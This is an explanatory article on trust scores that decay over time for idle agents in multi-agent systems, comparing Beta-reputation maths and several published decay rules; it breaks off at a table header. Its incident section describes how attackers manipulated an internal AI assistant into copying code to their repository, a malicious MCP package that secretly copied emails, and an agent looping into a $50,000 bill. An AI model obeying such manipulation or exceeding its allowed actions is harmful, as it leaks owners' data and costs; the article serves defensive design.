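# Trust scores that fall with time: handling dormant agents in long-running multi-agent systems

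## What a trust score is and what it is used for

A trust score is a number that estimates how likely an agent in a multi-agent system is to do its next task acceptably. Other agents, and the people who run the system, use it to decide what the agent may do. A software agent is a program that carries out tasks on someone's behalf, with some freedom over how it does them. It may be a short set of rules or a large language model with access to tools. In a multi-agent system, several agents share an environment and pass work, information and requests to one another. A long-running system operates for months, during which its agents join, leave, receive updates and sit idle between jobs.

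A finance department might use a group of agents to process its supplier invoices. When two agents could handle the same batch, the coordinating agent needs some basis for choosing between them. When the work comes back, somebody has to decide how much of it to check, because checking every entry can take as much effort as redoing the job. Somebody also has to decide which agents may post entries to the ledger without approval. All three decisions depend on how likely an agent is to do its next job correctly, so one estimate can serve for all of them.

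Designers often link trust scores to permissions through tiers, which are bands of scores that each carry a set of permissions. In the finance department, an agent below 0.60 might work only on copies of the books, with a person checking every result. Between 0.60 and 0.80, it might prepare real entries for someone else to approve, and at 0.80 or above it might post them itself.

Explicit trust values for programs came out of research on distributed artificial intelligence in the early 1990s, when designers mostly assumed that every agent would behave well. Marsh (1994), in *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Stirling, argued that this assumption holds only in the laboratory. He proposed that each agent hold a value for its trust in each other agent, from −1 for complete distrust to just under +1. He excluded +1, which would mean blind trust,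 because he thought trust requires weighing the other party. Marsh also limited his agents' memory to a period of time or a number of past interactions, so the question of how long a record should count dates from the start of the field. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, considered most existing reputation systems ad hoc and used statistics to derive their own for online commerce. Their system includes a forgetting factor, a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of older feedback each time new feedback arrives.

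### Trust, reputation and authentication

In *Trust and Reputation Systems*, Jøsang (2007) uses the sociologist Diego Gambetta's definition of trust as the subjective probability with which one individual expects another to perform an action on which the first one's welfare depends. Jøsang calls this reliability trust, which is the sense that matters here, and distinguishes it from decision trust, the willingness to depend on someone in a particular situation. His example is an old, worn rope hanging from a third-floor window. Someone who suspects the rope might snap will refuse to climb down it in a fire drill but will probably use it in a real fire, because staying put has become worse, even though their opinion of the rope is the same.

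A trust score measures only how reliable an agent is. The tier boundaries should account for the consequences of a mistake, since a score high enough for drafting a report may be far too low for releasing a payment. Marsh's agents kept the two separate in the same way, by comparing their trust in another agent with a "cooperation threshold". In his usual formula, this threshold rose with the perceived risk and importance of the task and fell with the other agent's perceived competence.

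Trust is also specific to a task. Marsh remarked that he might trust his brother to drive him to the airport but not to fly the plane. Similarly, a system has no grounds for using a score an agent earned by reconciling invoices to decide whether that agent may negotiate with suppliers.

According to Jøsang, the economist Oliver Williamson argued in 1993 that the concept of trust adds nothing to reliability, utility and risk, which economists already use. This seems right about the score itself, which is a reliability estimate under another name. Jøsang replies that economic models do not explain how to collect the relevant information, process it securely and make it available when a decision is made. Most of the engineering involves these tasks.

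Reputation is an estimate pooled from the ratings of many parties, and it can differ from one party's own trust in an agent. Jøsang gives the example "I trust you despite your bad reputation," said by someone whose private experience outweighs the common view. Jøsang and Ismail's system pools records by adding them. If one department has accepted 18 of an agent's jobs and rejected 2, and another has accepted 30 and rejected 10, the pooled record is 48 accepted and 12 rejected. The addition is valid only if the records are independent, so nobody may count the same job twice. Jøsang therefore wants each party to pass on only what it has seen first-hand.

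Pooled ratings can also come from raters with ulterior motives. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had earned good ratings, partly through honest sales and partly by praising each other. The buyer grew suspicious just before the purchase, and the sale fell through. Jøsang and Ismail's system can discount each rating according to the rater's own reputation. This helps against unknown raters, but less against a ring whose members have all built up good reputations.

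Authentication shows who an agent is but not how well it works. A valid key or certificate proves that a message comes from the agent named as its sender. In 1996, Rasmussen and Jansson called mechanisms such as authentication and access control "hard security" and social control mechanisms "soft security", terms that Jøsang also uses. Hard security keeps out parties that don't have permission to enter, but it doesn't protect against a party that has permission and does bad work.

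A trust score depends on authentication, because a record is useful only if others know which agent it describes. Jøsang and Ismail assume that every agent in their system is authenticated and that none can change its identity. Otherwise, an agent with a bad record could start again under a new name, which is known as whitewashing.

### Building the simplest score

A trust score is based on the recorded outcomes of past jobs. For an agent with *r* good outcomes and *s* bad ones, the obvious estimate is the success rate, *r*/(*r* + *s*), but this is unreliable when the record is short. After a single accepted job it is 1, which amounts to certainty, and before the first job it is undefined because it divides zero by zero.

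The Beta score avoids both problems by crediting every agent with one imaginary good outcome and one imaginary bad outcome at the start:

score = (*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2)

A new agent therefore starts at 1/2. This is the prior, the score of an agent about which nothing is known. One accepted job raises the score to 2/3, and a second raises it to 3/4. If someone then rejects a job, the score drops to 3/5. The imaginary outcomes stay in the formula, but after a hundred real ones they hardly affect the result.

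The prior does not have to be 1/2. *A Survey on Trust Modeling from a Bayesian Perspective* (Liu, 2018) gives the general form, in which the designer chooses both starting numbers. Starting with eight imaginary good outcomes and two imaginary bad ones would set the prior at 0.80. It would also make the score slow to change, because real evidence would have to outweigh ten imaginary outcomes. Such a choice can be reasonable. Jøsang cites 2001 work by Tadelis on how a member of a group inherits a starting reputation from the group, and a new copy of a well-tested agent is arguably in that position.

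Jøsang and Ismail also allow for partly satisfactory jobs, which might add 0.5 to *r* and 0.5 to *s*. They let valuable transactions add more than trivial ones, so an agent cannot build up a high score on jobs that hardly matter.

The fraction comes from probability theory, under the assumption that the agent has a fixed long-run rate of acceptable work, *p*, which nobody can observe directly. A curve over the possible values of *p*, from 0 to 1, shows how plausible each value is. The curve is flat before there is any evidence. Each good outcome multiplies its height at every point by *p*, which makes high rates relatively more plausible, and each bad outcome multiplies it by 1 − *p*, which does the reverse. After *r* good and *s* bad outcomes, the height is proportional to *p*^*r* × (1 − *p*)^*s*. This is a Beta distribution with parameters *r* + 1 and *s* + 1, and its mean is the score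 above.

In Jøsang and Ismail's example of seven good outcomes and one bad, the curve has a mean of 8/10 = 0.80 and peaks at 7/8 = 0.875. They call 0.80 the most likely value, but the most likely value is the peak. The mean is the average of all possible rates, weighted by their plausibility. It is also the probability that the next job will be good, so it is the right number to use when deciding whether to hand over that job.

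### The same score from very different records

For example, an agent in the finance department reconciles invoices against payments. Its reviewers have accepted 18 of its jobs and rejected 2. Its score is (18 + 1)/(18 + 2 + 2) = 19/22, or 0.86, which puts it in the tier of agents that can post entries without approval. Another agent, with 180 jobs accepted and 20 rejected, has the same 90% success rate but a score of 181/202, or 0.90.

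The small gap between the scores comes from the imaginary outcomes, which still slightly affect the shorter record. The curves differ more than the scores do, because many rates remain plausible after 20 jobs, while the curve after 200 jobs is much narrower. If the department needs an agent whose true rate is at least 0.80, the invoice agent has about an 18% chance of falling short, compared with about 1 in 10,000 for the other agent.

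| Accepted | Rejected | Score | Range that contains the true rate with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.03 to 0.98 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.70 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 to 0.99 |
| 18 | 2 | 0.86 | 0.70 to 0.97 |
| 180 | 20 | 0.90 | 0.85 to 0.93 |

An agent whose only outcomes are three accepted jobs scores 0.80, which is enough to post to the ledger in the finance department's scheme, although the evidence is compatible with a true rate of 0.40. A designer can guard against this by requiring a minimum number of outcomes, or by comparing the tier boundary with the low end of the range instead of the score. If the low end had to reach 0.80, the invoice agent would not qualify, but its colleague would.

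The table also has two agents at 0.50, one unknown and the other well known to be mediocre. Marsh's scheme has much the same ambiguity, since a trust value of zero may mean either that an agent has never met the other party or that experience has brought the value to zero. A single number cannot distinguish these cases, so a system that needs to tell them apart has to store the amount of evidence alongside the score.

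Some published systems report the same information on a different scale. Jøsang and Ismail's scale runs from −1 to 1, with 0 as neutral, so the invoice agent's 0.86 becomes 0.73. A threshold copied between systems with different scales will be wrong unless it is converted.

### Sixty days later

After its twentieth job, the invoice agent receives no work for 60 days, so it produces no outcomes. Nobody withdraws its credentials, so it can still log in, read the ledger and post entries. It is now a dormant agent, which is an agent that has produced no new evidence for a stated period but still has its identity and access.

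On day 60, *r* is still 18 and *s* is still 2, so the score is still 19/22 = 0.86. It would be the same on day 600, because the formula has no term for time. The 95% range is still 0.70 to 0.97, as it was on the day of the last job. The agent stays in its tier, and it will also pass an authentication check because its key has not changed.

Static trust is trust that someone grants once, or computes from a record that never loses weight with age. ElSalamouny et al. (2009) call the Beta model static because it gives each party a fixed probability of success. Liu explains where this assumption enters the calculation. A general Bayesian trust model first predicts how an agent's reliability may have changed since the last observation, then corrects that prediction with the new outcome. The plain Beta model uses the old estimate as the prediction, which treats reliability as unchanged from one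 step to the next.

If that assumption were true, 0.86 would be the correct score on day 60, because an agent whose rate cannot change is as reliable after two idle months as before, and its old jobs are as informative as new ones would be. But a real agent's rate can change while it is idle. Someone may replace its language model, suppliers may switch to a different invoice format, or an intruder may obtain its key, and none of these events changes *r* or *s*.

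## Deciding whether silence is a reason to trust an agent less

Whether silence should lower a trust score depends on how often agents change while idle and how unreliable they are afterwards. Static trust can also fail without any idle period, when an agent's owner deliberately builds a good record and then abuses it.

### Forgotten accounts and agents

An idle AI agent with working credentials offers an intruder the same opening as a neglected account. Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack* (2024) describes an attack on the company's own accounts and applications, in which a group that the US and UK governments link to Russian foreign intelligence got in through an old test account. The group used password spraying, which means trying a few common passwords on many accounts. It kept the number of attempts low and routed them through home internet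 addresses so they didn't stand out. The test account had no multifactor authentication, so a correct password was enough.

The group used that account to find an old test application that still had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate systems. The group created malicious applications, made a new user account to approve them, and used the old test application to give them a role with access to mailboxes. Microsoft (2024) dated the break-in to late November 2023 and its discovery to 12 January 2024, so the intruders went undetected for six or seven weeks.

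The test application had kept its privileges after people stopped paying attention to it. If those privileges had depended on a score that fell with disuse, the application might have lost them before the group arrived. This is a guess, because Microsoft calls the application "legacy" without saying when it was last used. Multifactor authentication would have been a more direct defence. Still, Microsoft advises other organisations to look harder at the privileges of unused identities.

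Companies now neglect AI agents in much the same way. As Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data*, Arrakis Security analyzed thousands of agents in its customers' production systems over 12 weeks. About 76% of the enabled agents had not run in 60 days, and 44% had not run in 180 days. Outsiders could still start about a quarter of the dormant agents through unsigned webhooks, which are web addresses that start a program when they receive a request, without requiring proof of who sent it. An agent started this way runs with whatever credentials and connections it has stored.

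Arrakis sells security for AI agents, so it benefits from alarming figures, and its customers may not resemble other companies. Its count also includes agents that run only once a month or once a quarter. A quarterly agent is idle for about 90 days between runs, so it can look dormant at 60 days while working as intended. Quarterly schedules can't explain the 44%, because an agent idle for 180 days has missed at least one quarterly run. Those agents must be on longer schedules, in reserve, or abandoned. The analysis also doesn't report how many dormant agents were attacked, so it shows the opportunity for takeovers but not their frequency.

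Arrakis's chief executive, Tal Baron, says "nobody removes anything, because in most companies nobody owns it." A survey of 418 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit industry body, gives this some support. Only 21% of respondents had a formal process for decommissioning agents, and 82% had discovered agents in the past year that they hadn't known about. The Alliance uses "retirement debt" to mean the risk that builds up when agents keep permissions and credentials after their work has ended. Token Security, which also sells agent security, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

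Old credentials make the problem worse, because a thief can use a stolen key until it stops working. In Cloud Security Alliance's *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026), a third of organisations were unsure how often they replaced their agents' credentials, and 9% rarely or never did. Arrakis found that 19% of agents used keys and tokens that never expire. According to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026), the security firm Mandiant responded in March to attacks by a group known as TeamPCP, which stole credentials for AI services. Someone who steals an idle agent's key also gets its trust score, because the system attaches the record to the identity and cannot detect who is using it.

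### New software under an old name

An agent's name usually refers to a collection of parts, including a language model, a prompt, tools and the software libraries these depend on. The owner and the outside suppliers of these parts can change them without changing the name. After a change, the agent's record describes a combination of parts that no longer exists.

Axios, a library that many JavaScript programs use to make web requests, is a recent example. Biometric Update's *AI agents are already inside your digital infrastructure* cites a press release about an attack on 31 March 2026, in which North Korean state hackers hijacked the main maintainer's credentials for npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. The first infection came 89 seconds after the hackers published their version. The security company SentinelOne also reports blocking a trojaned version of LiteLLM, a library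 for calling language models, after an autonomous coding assistant made the update with no person involved. SentinelOne uses the speed of these attacks to sell its product, but it is clear enough that whoever controls a component's name in a registry can change what every agent using it will run after its next update.

Most replacements are harmless, and many are improvements. A provider might release a better model under the same name and raise the invoice agent's true success rate from 0.86 to 0.92. Its 20 old jobs would still be weaker evidence about its next job, because a different model did them. A replacement is therefore a reason to be less sure about an agent, but only sometimes a reason to expect worse work.

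Incident reports are a poor guide to how often replacements do damage, because they cover the cases where something went badly wrong. They leave out agents that nothing happened to and agents that became slightly less accurate without anyone noticing.

### Changes around the agent

An agent can also become less reliable even if none of its parts change. Suppose the finance department's largest supplier adopts a new invoice format during the invoice agent's 60 idle days. The agent got 18 out of 20 jobs right in the old format, but it might get 12 out of 20 right in the new one.

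The break-in at Microsoft is partly an example of this. The company says that if the same team deployed the old test environment today, mandatory policy would ensure it had multifactor authentication. This implies that the rules tightened after the team set it up, so an environment that was once ordinary became a weak point even though nobody had changed it.

The data an agent reads can change too. Mandiant warns that a poisoned data source can turn a trusted agent into a channel for exploring a company's internal network. An agent can also outlive its purpose. The trade publication SC Media gives the example of marketing agents that still have write access to a database months after their campaign has finished. It gives no figures, but its explanation is plausible. Companies manage agents with procedures designed for service accounts, which are accounts used by programs. These procedures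 remove access when an application shuts down, not when a task ends.

### Switching off inactive accounts

Security standards have treated inactivity as a risk for years, mostly by setting a cut-off. AC-2(3), a control in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalogue SP 800-53, calls for organisations to disable accounts that have been inactive for a period each organisation chooses (CSF Tools, *AC-2(3)*).

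The limits vary widely. Control 5.3 of the Center for Internet Security's account-management guidance recommends deleting or disabling dormant accounts after 45 days "where supported". A US defence configuration rule, STIG Viewer's *V-270204* (2025), sets the limit at 35 days. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *AC-2(3) Account Management* allows 180 days. For accounts that don't belong to people, such as those of devices, the US government's cloud approval programme lets the service provider decide, according to myctrl.tools' *AC-2 (03) Account Management*. On day 60, the invoice agent would have lost its access under the 35-day and 45-day limits but kept all of it under the 180-day limit. The longest limit is about five times the shortest, which suggests that these limits are based more on convention than on measurements of risk.

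The official reason for disabling inactive accounts is that nobody is watching them. STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-171 v2* explains that a similar US requirement exists because attackers may use an inactive identifier to gain undetected access, which its owner may not notice. This argument concerns takeovers and doesn't address whether the legitimate user has become worse at the job. An employee who returns from two months' leave normally gets the same permissions back. A trust score also has to allow for replaced models and changed invoice formats.

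CIS's procedure for finding dormant accounts assumes that the organisation has a full inventory of its accounts and can look up when each was last active. The first assumption is doubtful for AI agents if 82% of organisations keep finding agents they didn't know about. A decay rule also needs a full inventory, because a system can't lower the score of an agent that isn't on its list.

The second assumption causes a less obvious problem. CIS gives the last login as an example of activity, so an agent that checks an empty inbox every morning would never count as inactive, even though it produces no work that anyone could judge. An intruder's logins would also count as activity, so Microsoft's old test account would have looked active from late November onwards. For a trust score, it makes more sense to measure silence from the last outcome that somebody checked.

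A cut-off also treats an account as fully acceptable on day 44 and unacceptable on day 46. This is tolerable for people because they can ask for their access back, but an agent that runs quarterly would lose access before every run. A separate CIS safeguard for service accounts calls for a named owner, a stated purpose and a review at least every quarter. This seems better suited to scheduled agents, since a reviewer can see that a three-month gap is normal for a quarterly agent.

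### How far the score should fall

A simple probability model shows how much trust an agent should lose by a given day, based on the hazard rate, *h*. This is the chance per unit of time that the agent changes so that its old record no longer describes it. If *h* is 1% a day, the chance that no such change has happened is 0.99 after one day and 0.99 × 0.99 after two. After *t* days it is 0.99ᵗ, which is very close to exp(−*ht*). After 60 days this is exp(−0.6), or about 0.55.

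If nothing has changed, the agent is still as reliable as its record suggests, and *p* stands for that value. If something has changed, the best guess is some other value, *b*. Weighting the two values by their probabilities gives the expected reliability:

expected reliability = *p* × exp(−*ht*) + *b* × (1 − exp(−*ht*)) = *b* + (*p* − *b*) × exp(−*ht*)

On the day of the last job, the score equals *p*. As the silence continues, it moves towards *b*, quickly at first and then more slowly. With *h* at 1% a day, the gap between the score and *b* halves about every 69 days.

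For the invoice agent, *p* is 19/22, or about 0.86. If *b* is 0.5, the same as the prior for an unknown agent, the expected reliability on day 60 is 0.5 + 0.364 × 0.549, or 0.70. The score falls below 0.80 after about 19 days, and the agent loses its permission to post to the ledger. After about 129 days, the agent drops into the lowest tier.

This calculation could serve as the prediction step in Liu's general Bayesian model. The plain Beta score amounts to setting *h* to zero.

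The result depends heavily on *h*:

| Hazard rate per day | Average time until a change | Score on day 60 | Score on day 180 | Time until the score crosses 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 27 years | 0.86 | 0.86 | 5 years |
| 0.1% | 2.7 years | 0.84 | 0.80 | 192 days |
| 0.5% | 200 days | 0.77 | 0.65 | 38 days |
| 1% | 100 days | 0.70 | 0.56 | 19 days |
| 2% | 50 days | 0.61 | 0.51 | 10 days |

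The 1% hazard rate here is only an illustration, and estimating a real one is a separate problem. The score also depends on *b*. If every change were a hostile takeover, *b* would be close to 0, and at 1% a day the invoice agent's score would fall below the 0.80 boundary after about 8 days. If changes were mostly routine updates that left agents at 0.80, its score would never fall below that boundary.

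A designer can calculate both the hazard rate and *b* from separate causes. Suppose that each day there is a 0.1% chance of a takeover, which leaves the agent with a reliability of 0. There is also a 0.5% chance that someone replaces a component, which leaves 0.6, and a 0.4% chance that the surroundings change, which leaves 0.5. The three rates add up to a hazard rate of 1%. Averaging the three reliabilities, weighted by each cause's share of that total, gives a *b* of 0.5. These figures are invented, but they reproduce the example above.

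A single trust score can obscure a small but serious risk. On day 60, there is a 55% chance that the agent is unchanged, a 41% chance that it is less reliable because it was replaced or its surroundings changed, and a 4.5% chance that an intruder controls it. The average of 0.70 is a fair guide to the share of its invoices that will be correct, but the 4.5% matters far more when deciding whether to let it release payments. A designer may want a separate check for actions that an intruder could exploit.

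The model assumes that every idle day is equally risky, although real changes tend to cluster around events such as a model release or the start of a financial year. It also includes only the first change, so it leaves out any later repair. And if an agent's record is worse than *b*, silence raises its score. Under the same assumptions, an agent at 0.30 would rise to 0.39 after 60 idle days. This is partly reasonable, since a change could hardly make such an agent much worse, but few designers would want an agent to gain trust by doing nothing.

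### Whether an unchanged program can spoil

An obvious objection is that silence isn't misconduct. The invoice agent's 60 idle days may only mean that no invoices needed reconciling, and a program doesn't forget how to read an invoice the way a person might.

Decay can also reinforce itself. A coordinating agent that always picks the candidate with the highest score will stop choosing the invoice agent once its score starts to drop. Without work, the invoice agent can't produce the outcomes that would raise its score again, so two idle weeks could put it at the bottom of the list.

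The objection is correct for a program that really is unchanged, and the formula accounts for this. When *h* is close to zero, exp(−*ht*) stays close to 1 and the score hardly changes. A small program that converts currencies at fixed rates on an isolated machine might belong in the top row of the table, where 180 days of silence lowers the score by less than 0.01. Applying a 1% daily hazard to it would be a mistake and would make somebody re-check work that had no reason to go wrong.

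The formula lowers a silent agent's score because the system has had no chance to find out whether something changed, not because silence is bad behaviour. A busy agent faces many of the same risks, but its new jobs soon reveal a drop in quality and gradually replace the old ones as the basis for its score. The age of the evidence is therefore what matters, since a busy agent's 200-day-old jobs are no better a guide to its present state than an idle agent's.

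Owners can often check for changes directly, which is better than assuming them. They can store a digital fingerprint of the agent's model files, prompt and tools, then compare it when the agent is next needed. A match rules out a replacement, so that cause can be left out of the calculation. In the example with three causes, this leaves a hazard rate of 0.5% a day and lowers *b* to 0.4, because the remaining changes are worse on average. The invoice agent's score on day 60 rises from 0.70 to 0.74, and the score falls below 0.80 after about 30 days instead of 19.

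The improvement is modest because a fingerprint can't reveal a stolen key or a supplier's new invoice format. Owners also can't fingerprint a model that runs on a provider's servers, so they have to rely on the provider's version label. The reason to lower scores as time passes is that some changes leave no trace an owner can check. If those changes are rare, it would be better to lower scores only when a check finds a change.

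The reason for the silence should also affect the estimate. A quarterly agent with a named owner is expected to be silent between jobs, and someone will probably notice if it runs at the wrong time. An agent whose project has ended and whose owner has left may have been silent for the same 60 days, but it is more exposed to an undetected takeover. Using the same hazard rate for both would probably overestimate the risk for the scheduled agent and underestimate it for the abandoned one.

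### Agents that go bad while they are working

Decay does not protect against an agent that someone compromises while it is active. Its score has had little time to fall since its last interaction, and the agent may still be adding good outcomes to its record.

The postmark-mcp package shows how quickly a tool can become harmful. It let AI assistants send email through Postmark using the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting assistants to outside tools. Koi, the security company that exposed the package, found that a developer had copied Postmark's official code and published it on npm under the same name. Koi counted 15 clean versions before version 1.0.16 added a single line that sent a hidden copy of every email to the developer's server.

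Koi describes postmark-mcp as a tool people had come to use in their daily work before it became malicious, and warns that a package can be legitimate "for months" first. But Cybersecurity Help's *First malicious MCP server discovered stealing emails via rogue Postmark-MCP package* dates the package's publication to 15 September 2025 and the harmful version to only two days later. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* reports 1,643 total downloads before its removal, barely more than the 1,500 a week that Koi reports.

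At a hazard rate of 1% a day, two days of decay would take less than 0.01 off a score of 0.86. Even that small drop would not have applied, because decay applies only to idle packages and this one was in use. The harmful version kept delivering emails correctly, so a system that counted each delivery as a good outcome would have raised the package's score while it was stealing them. Someone who plans to abuse a good record can use the same weakness by doing small jobs well to keep the evidence recent.

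Mandiant's testers got a similar result without changing any software. They persuaded a company's internal AI assistant, which managed its code repositories, that it was taking part in an authorised security test. They then gave it an access token for a GitHub repository they controlled. GitHub, a code-hosting site, was on the company's list of approved sites, so the assistant was able to copy sensitive code there with its legitimate permissions.

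Some failures don't involve an attacker. In another of Mandiant's cases, an accounting agent got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 requests in under an hour, which cost about $50,000. Catching any of these agents requires monitoring their actions in real time. If a thief took over the invoice agent an hour after its last accepted job, its score would still be 0.86 and it would still have permission to post to the ledger.

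## Choosing what should fall: the estimate, the confidence or the score itself

Designers use the word "decay" for several different calculations, which can give the same idle agent very different scores. The invoice agent, for example, has a score of 0.86 and has been idle for 60 days at a decay rate of 0.01 a day. Each calculation uses the same fraction, exp(−0.01 × 60) or 0.549, but applies it to a different quantity. Scaling both parameters of the Beta distribution leaves the score at 0.86, scaling only the recorded outcomes lowers it to 0.84, scaling its distance from a neutral value lowers it to 0.70, and scaling the score itself lowers it to 0.47.

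### Lowering the confidence and keeping the score

In one recent protocol, agents vote on what to admit to a shared knowledge base, and agents with better records have more influence. Its designer, Johnson (2026), in *Deliberative Curation*, wanted to stop an old reputation from giving an agent permanent authority. His rule shrinks both parameters of the Beta distribution while the agent is silent:

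α(*t*) = α₀ × exp(−δ*t*)

β(*t*) = β₀ × exp(−δ*t*)

Here α is the number of good outcomes plus one, β is the number of bad outcomes plus one, δ is the decay rate and *t* is the time since the agent was last active. Over 60 days, the invoice agent's α falls from 19 to 10.43 and its β from 3 to 1.65. The score, α/(α + β), stays at 0.86 because α and β shrink by the same proportion. In this confidence-only decay, only the amount of evidence falls, from 22 to about 12, which makes the curve wider.

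The wider curve makes the score more sensitive to new outcomes. If reviewers reject the invoice agent's first job after the break, its score drops to 0.798, just below the boundary for posting to the ledger. Without decay, the same rejection would leave it at 19/23, or 0.83.

Under Johnson's formulas, an agent that stopped work years ago would keep its tier, and decay alone would never reduce its vote, although he says that agents must keep participating to maintain high influence. His decay rule doesn't change any of the inputs to voting weight or tier. He calculates an agent's voting weight from its mean score and how much other agents trust it, and he sets its tier using the mean score and the number of past interactions.

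His simulation also doesn't show whether the decay rule helps. He ran 100 simulated agents for 500 rounds with a decay rate of 0.01 per round. He switched off other parts of the protocol one at a time to measure their effect, but he never switched off decay, and he left the choice of rate for future work. Each round produced two new items with five reviewers each, so an agent reviewed something about once every ten rounds on average, and few agents can have been silent for long.

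Confidence-only decay affects permissions only if the decision takes confidence into account. One way is to compare the tier boundary with a cautious bound, such as the mean minus one standard deviation. For a Beta distribution with mean *m* and total evidence *n* = α + β, the standard deviation is the square root of *m*(1 − *m*)/(*n* + 1). The invoice agent's standard deviation is 0.072 on the day of its last job and 0.095 on day 60, so its bound falls from 0.79 to 0.77.

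The finance department would have to reset its tiers to use this bound, because the invoice agent would be below a boundary of 0.80 from the start. With a boundary of 0.78, it would lose its permission after 33 days.

The bound also levels off too high. However long the invoice agent is idle, its standard deviation can't exceed 0.34, so its bound never drops below 0.52. A new agent's bound is 0.21. After about 240 days, the invoice agent's score rests on less evidence than the two imaginary outcomes a new agent starts with, yet the invoice agent still ranks far higher.

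### Fading the outcomes and keeping the prior

Jøsang and Ismail apply their forgetting factor only to the recorded outcomes, so the two imaginary outcomes keep their full weight. They reason that old feedback may be less relevant because an agent can change its behaviour, and they suggest choosing the factor according to how quickly the agent is likely to change.

In the published version, when feedback arrives, the system multiplies the old total of good outcomes by a factor between 0 and 1 and adds the new feedback, then does the same for bad outcomes. With a factor of 1, all past feedback keeps its full weight, and with a factor of 0, only the latest feedback counts. A dormant agent receives no feedback, so its score doesn't change, and any test of the published rule covers only active agents.

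A designer who wants outcomes to fade during silence has to tie the factor to the calendar:

score(*t*) = (*r* × *f* + 1) / ((*r* + *s*) × *f* + 2), where *f* = exp(−0.01*t*)

By day 60, the invoice agent's 18 accepted jobs count as 9.88 and its 2 rejected jobs as 1.10, which gives a score of 10.88/12.98, or 0.84. The score takes 120 days to fall below 0.80 and approaches 0.5, the score of an unknown agent. The cautious bound falls from 0.79 to 0.74 in 60 days, more than it would if only the confidence decayed, because the mean falls as the curve widens.

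Outcome fading also makes scores based on long records fall more slowly. The invoice agent's colleague, with 180 jobs accepted and 20 rejected, keeps a score above 0.80 for 351 days. This makes sense if agents drift gradually, but much less if the main risk is a replaced model or a stolen key. After a sudden change, a record of 200 jobs is as outdated as a record of 20. The extra jobs give better evidence of how well the agent used to work, but they don't make a takeover less likely.

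Some systems discard old outcomes altogether. Gkorou cites eBay and the freelancing site eLance, which let users look at the past one or six months. With a one-month window, the invoice agent would have no record by day 60 and would score 0.5. With a six-month window, it would still score 0.86. According to Gkorou, a short history forces everyone to keep behaving well, because a member can't build up a good name over years and then exploit it. But the system may also delete important information about its most reputable members.

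### Pulling the score towards a neutral value

A designer can also ignore the individual outcomes and apply decay to the finished score. Iftekhar, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *ReputationChain*, do this for companies that trade with one another in a supply chain. They reject decay towards zero because it would treat inactivity as failure, and they pull the score towards a neutral value instead:

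score(*t*) = *R*₀ + (*R* − *R*₀) × exp(−γ*t* / (1 + κ*V*))

*R* is the score at the start of the silence, *R*₀ is the neutral value of 0.5, and γ is the basic decay rate. *V* is the number of verified interactions, and κ controls how much a long record slows the decay. When κ is zero, the formula becomes the earlier hazard-rate formula with *b* set to 0.5, and the invoice agent's score falls to 0.70 by day 60.

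Iftekhar and colleagues set κ to 0.3 in their main experiment. The invoice agent's 20 jobs would then make its score fall seven times more slowly, so it would still be 0.83 on day 60. The score of the agent with 200 jobs would fall 61 times more slowly and take more than 11 years to move halfway to 0.5, so trust in a busy agent would be close to static. The formula also counts jobs regardless of the period they span, so an agent that did all 200 in a week would get the same protection as one that spread them evenly over two years.

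Iftekhar and colleagues introduced this slower decay to protect honest newcomers, whose scores can sink between their infrequent jobs. They simulated 60 companies for 40 days, including 20 newcomers that traded about once every three days and succeeded 90% of the time. With κ at zero, 36% of newcomers finished below the trust threshold of 0.65, compared with 17% when κ was 0.3. Both versions processed identical histories in each of 30 runs.

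However, none of the companies in this experiment became less reliable, so the result shows the benefit of slower decay but not its drawback. When decay is slower, a company that becomes unreliable while dormant keeps a high score for longer. Iftekhar and colleagues also list on-off behaviour and whitewashing among the attacks they did not test.

Trust State Protocol's *Decay Function*, an unsigned specification on a blog, gives the same formula without the adjustment for long records. It describes decay as growing uncertainty and says the neutral value does not represent distrust. This is a sensible way to explain the rule to an agent's owner, but it makes no difference to a system that receives only the score. At 0.70, the invoice agent gets the same permissions as an active agent whose work is good 70% of the time.

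### Pulling the score towards zero

The harshest rule comes from work on skills, which are add-ons that give an AI agent new abilities, such as searching the web or querying a database. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, multiplies the whole score by the surviving fraction:

score(*t*) = *T*₀ × exp(−λ*t*)

*T*₀ is the score when the developer last updated the skill, and λ is 0.01 per day by default. Bhardwaj argues that a neglected skill becomes riskier as vulnerabilities go unpatched, its dependencies age, and the agents that use it change. He also requires that trust never rise just because time has passed.

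If the finance department applied this rule to the invoice agent, the agent's score would fall below 0.80 after 8 days, drop below an unknown agent's score of 0.5 after 55 days, and reach 0.47 by day 60. After day 55, the owner could get a higher score by deleting the agent and registering it again under a new name, so the rule would encourage whitewashing by an agent with a good record.

A success probability of zero would mean that the agent is certain to fail, which inactivity alone cannot show. Bhardwaj's score for a skill combines ratings for the publisher's identity, the results of an automated code scan, the skill's popularity and its security history. This score is not a success probability, so a low value can reasonably mean that these checks are out of date and somebody should repeat them.

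Comparisons with new skills are still a problem. Under the default weights, a new skill from an anonymous publisher scores 0.5 if the scan finds nothing and it has no history of security incidents. A popular skill that started at 0.85 falls below 0.5 after 53 days without an update, although a small, finished tool may go much longer without needing one.

Bhardwaj tested the rule by calculating the score of an abandoned skill that starts at 0.85. The formula gives 0.35 after 90 days and 0.14 after 180. He didn't compare those scores with what happened to real abandoned skills, and he notes that half the default rate would be closer to the observed risk in unmaintained packages.

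An update resets the score after a fresh evaluation. This works when the concern is neglect, but an update can also introduce harmful code, as one did with postmark-mcp, so the safety of the reset depends on the code scan that goes with it.

### The same rate, different results

The table compares the invoice agent with a bad agent that has had 2 jobs accepted and 18 rejected, which gives it a starting score of 3/22, or 0.14. Both have been idle for 60 days, and the decay rate is 0.01 a day.

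| What the rule does | Invoice agent, day 60 | Time until it falls below 0.80 | Bad agent, day 60 | Score after a very long silence |
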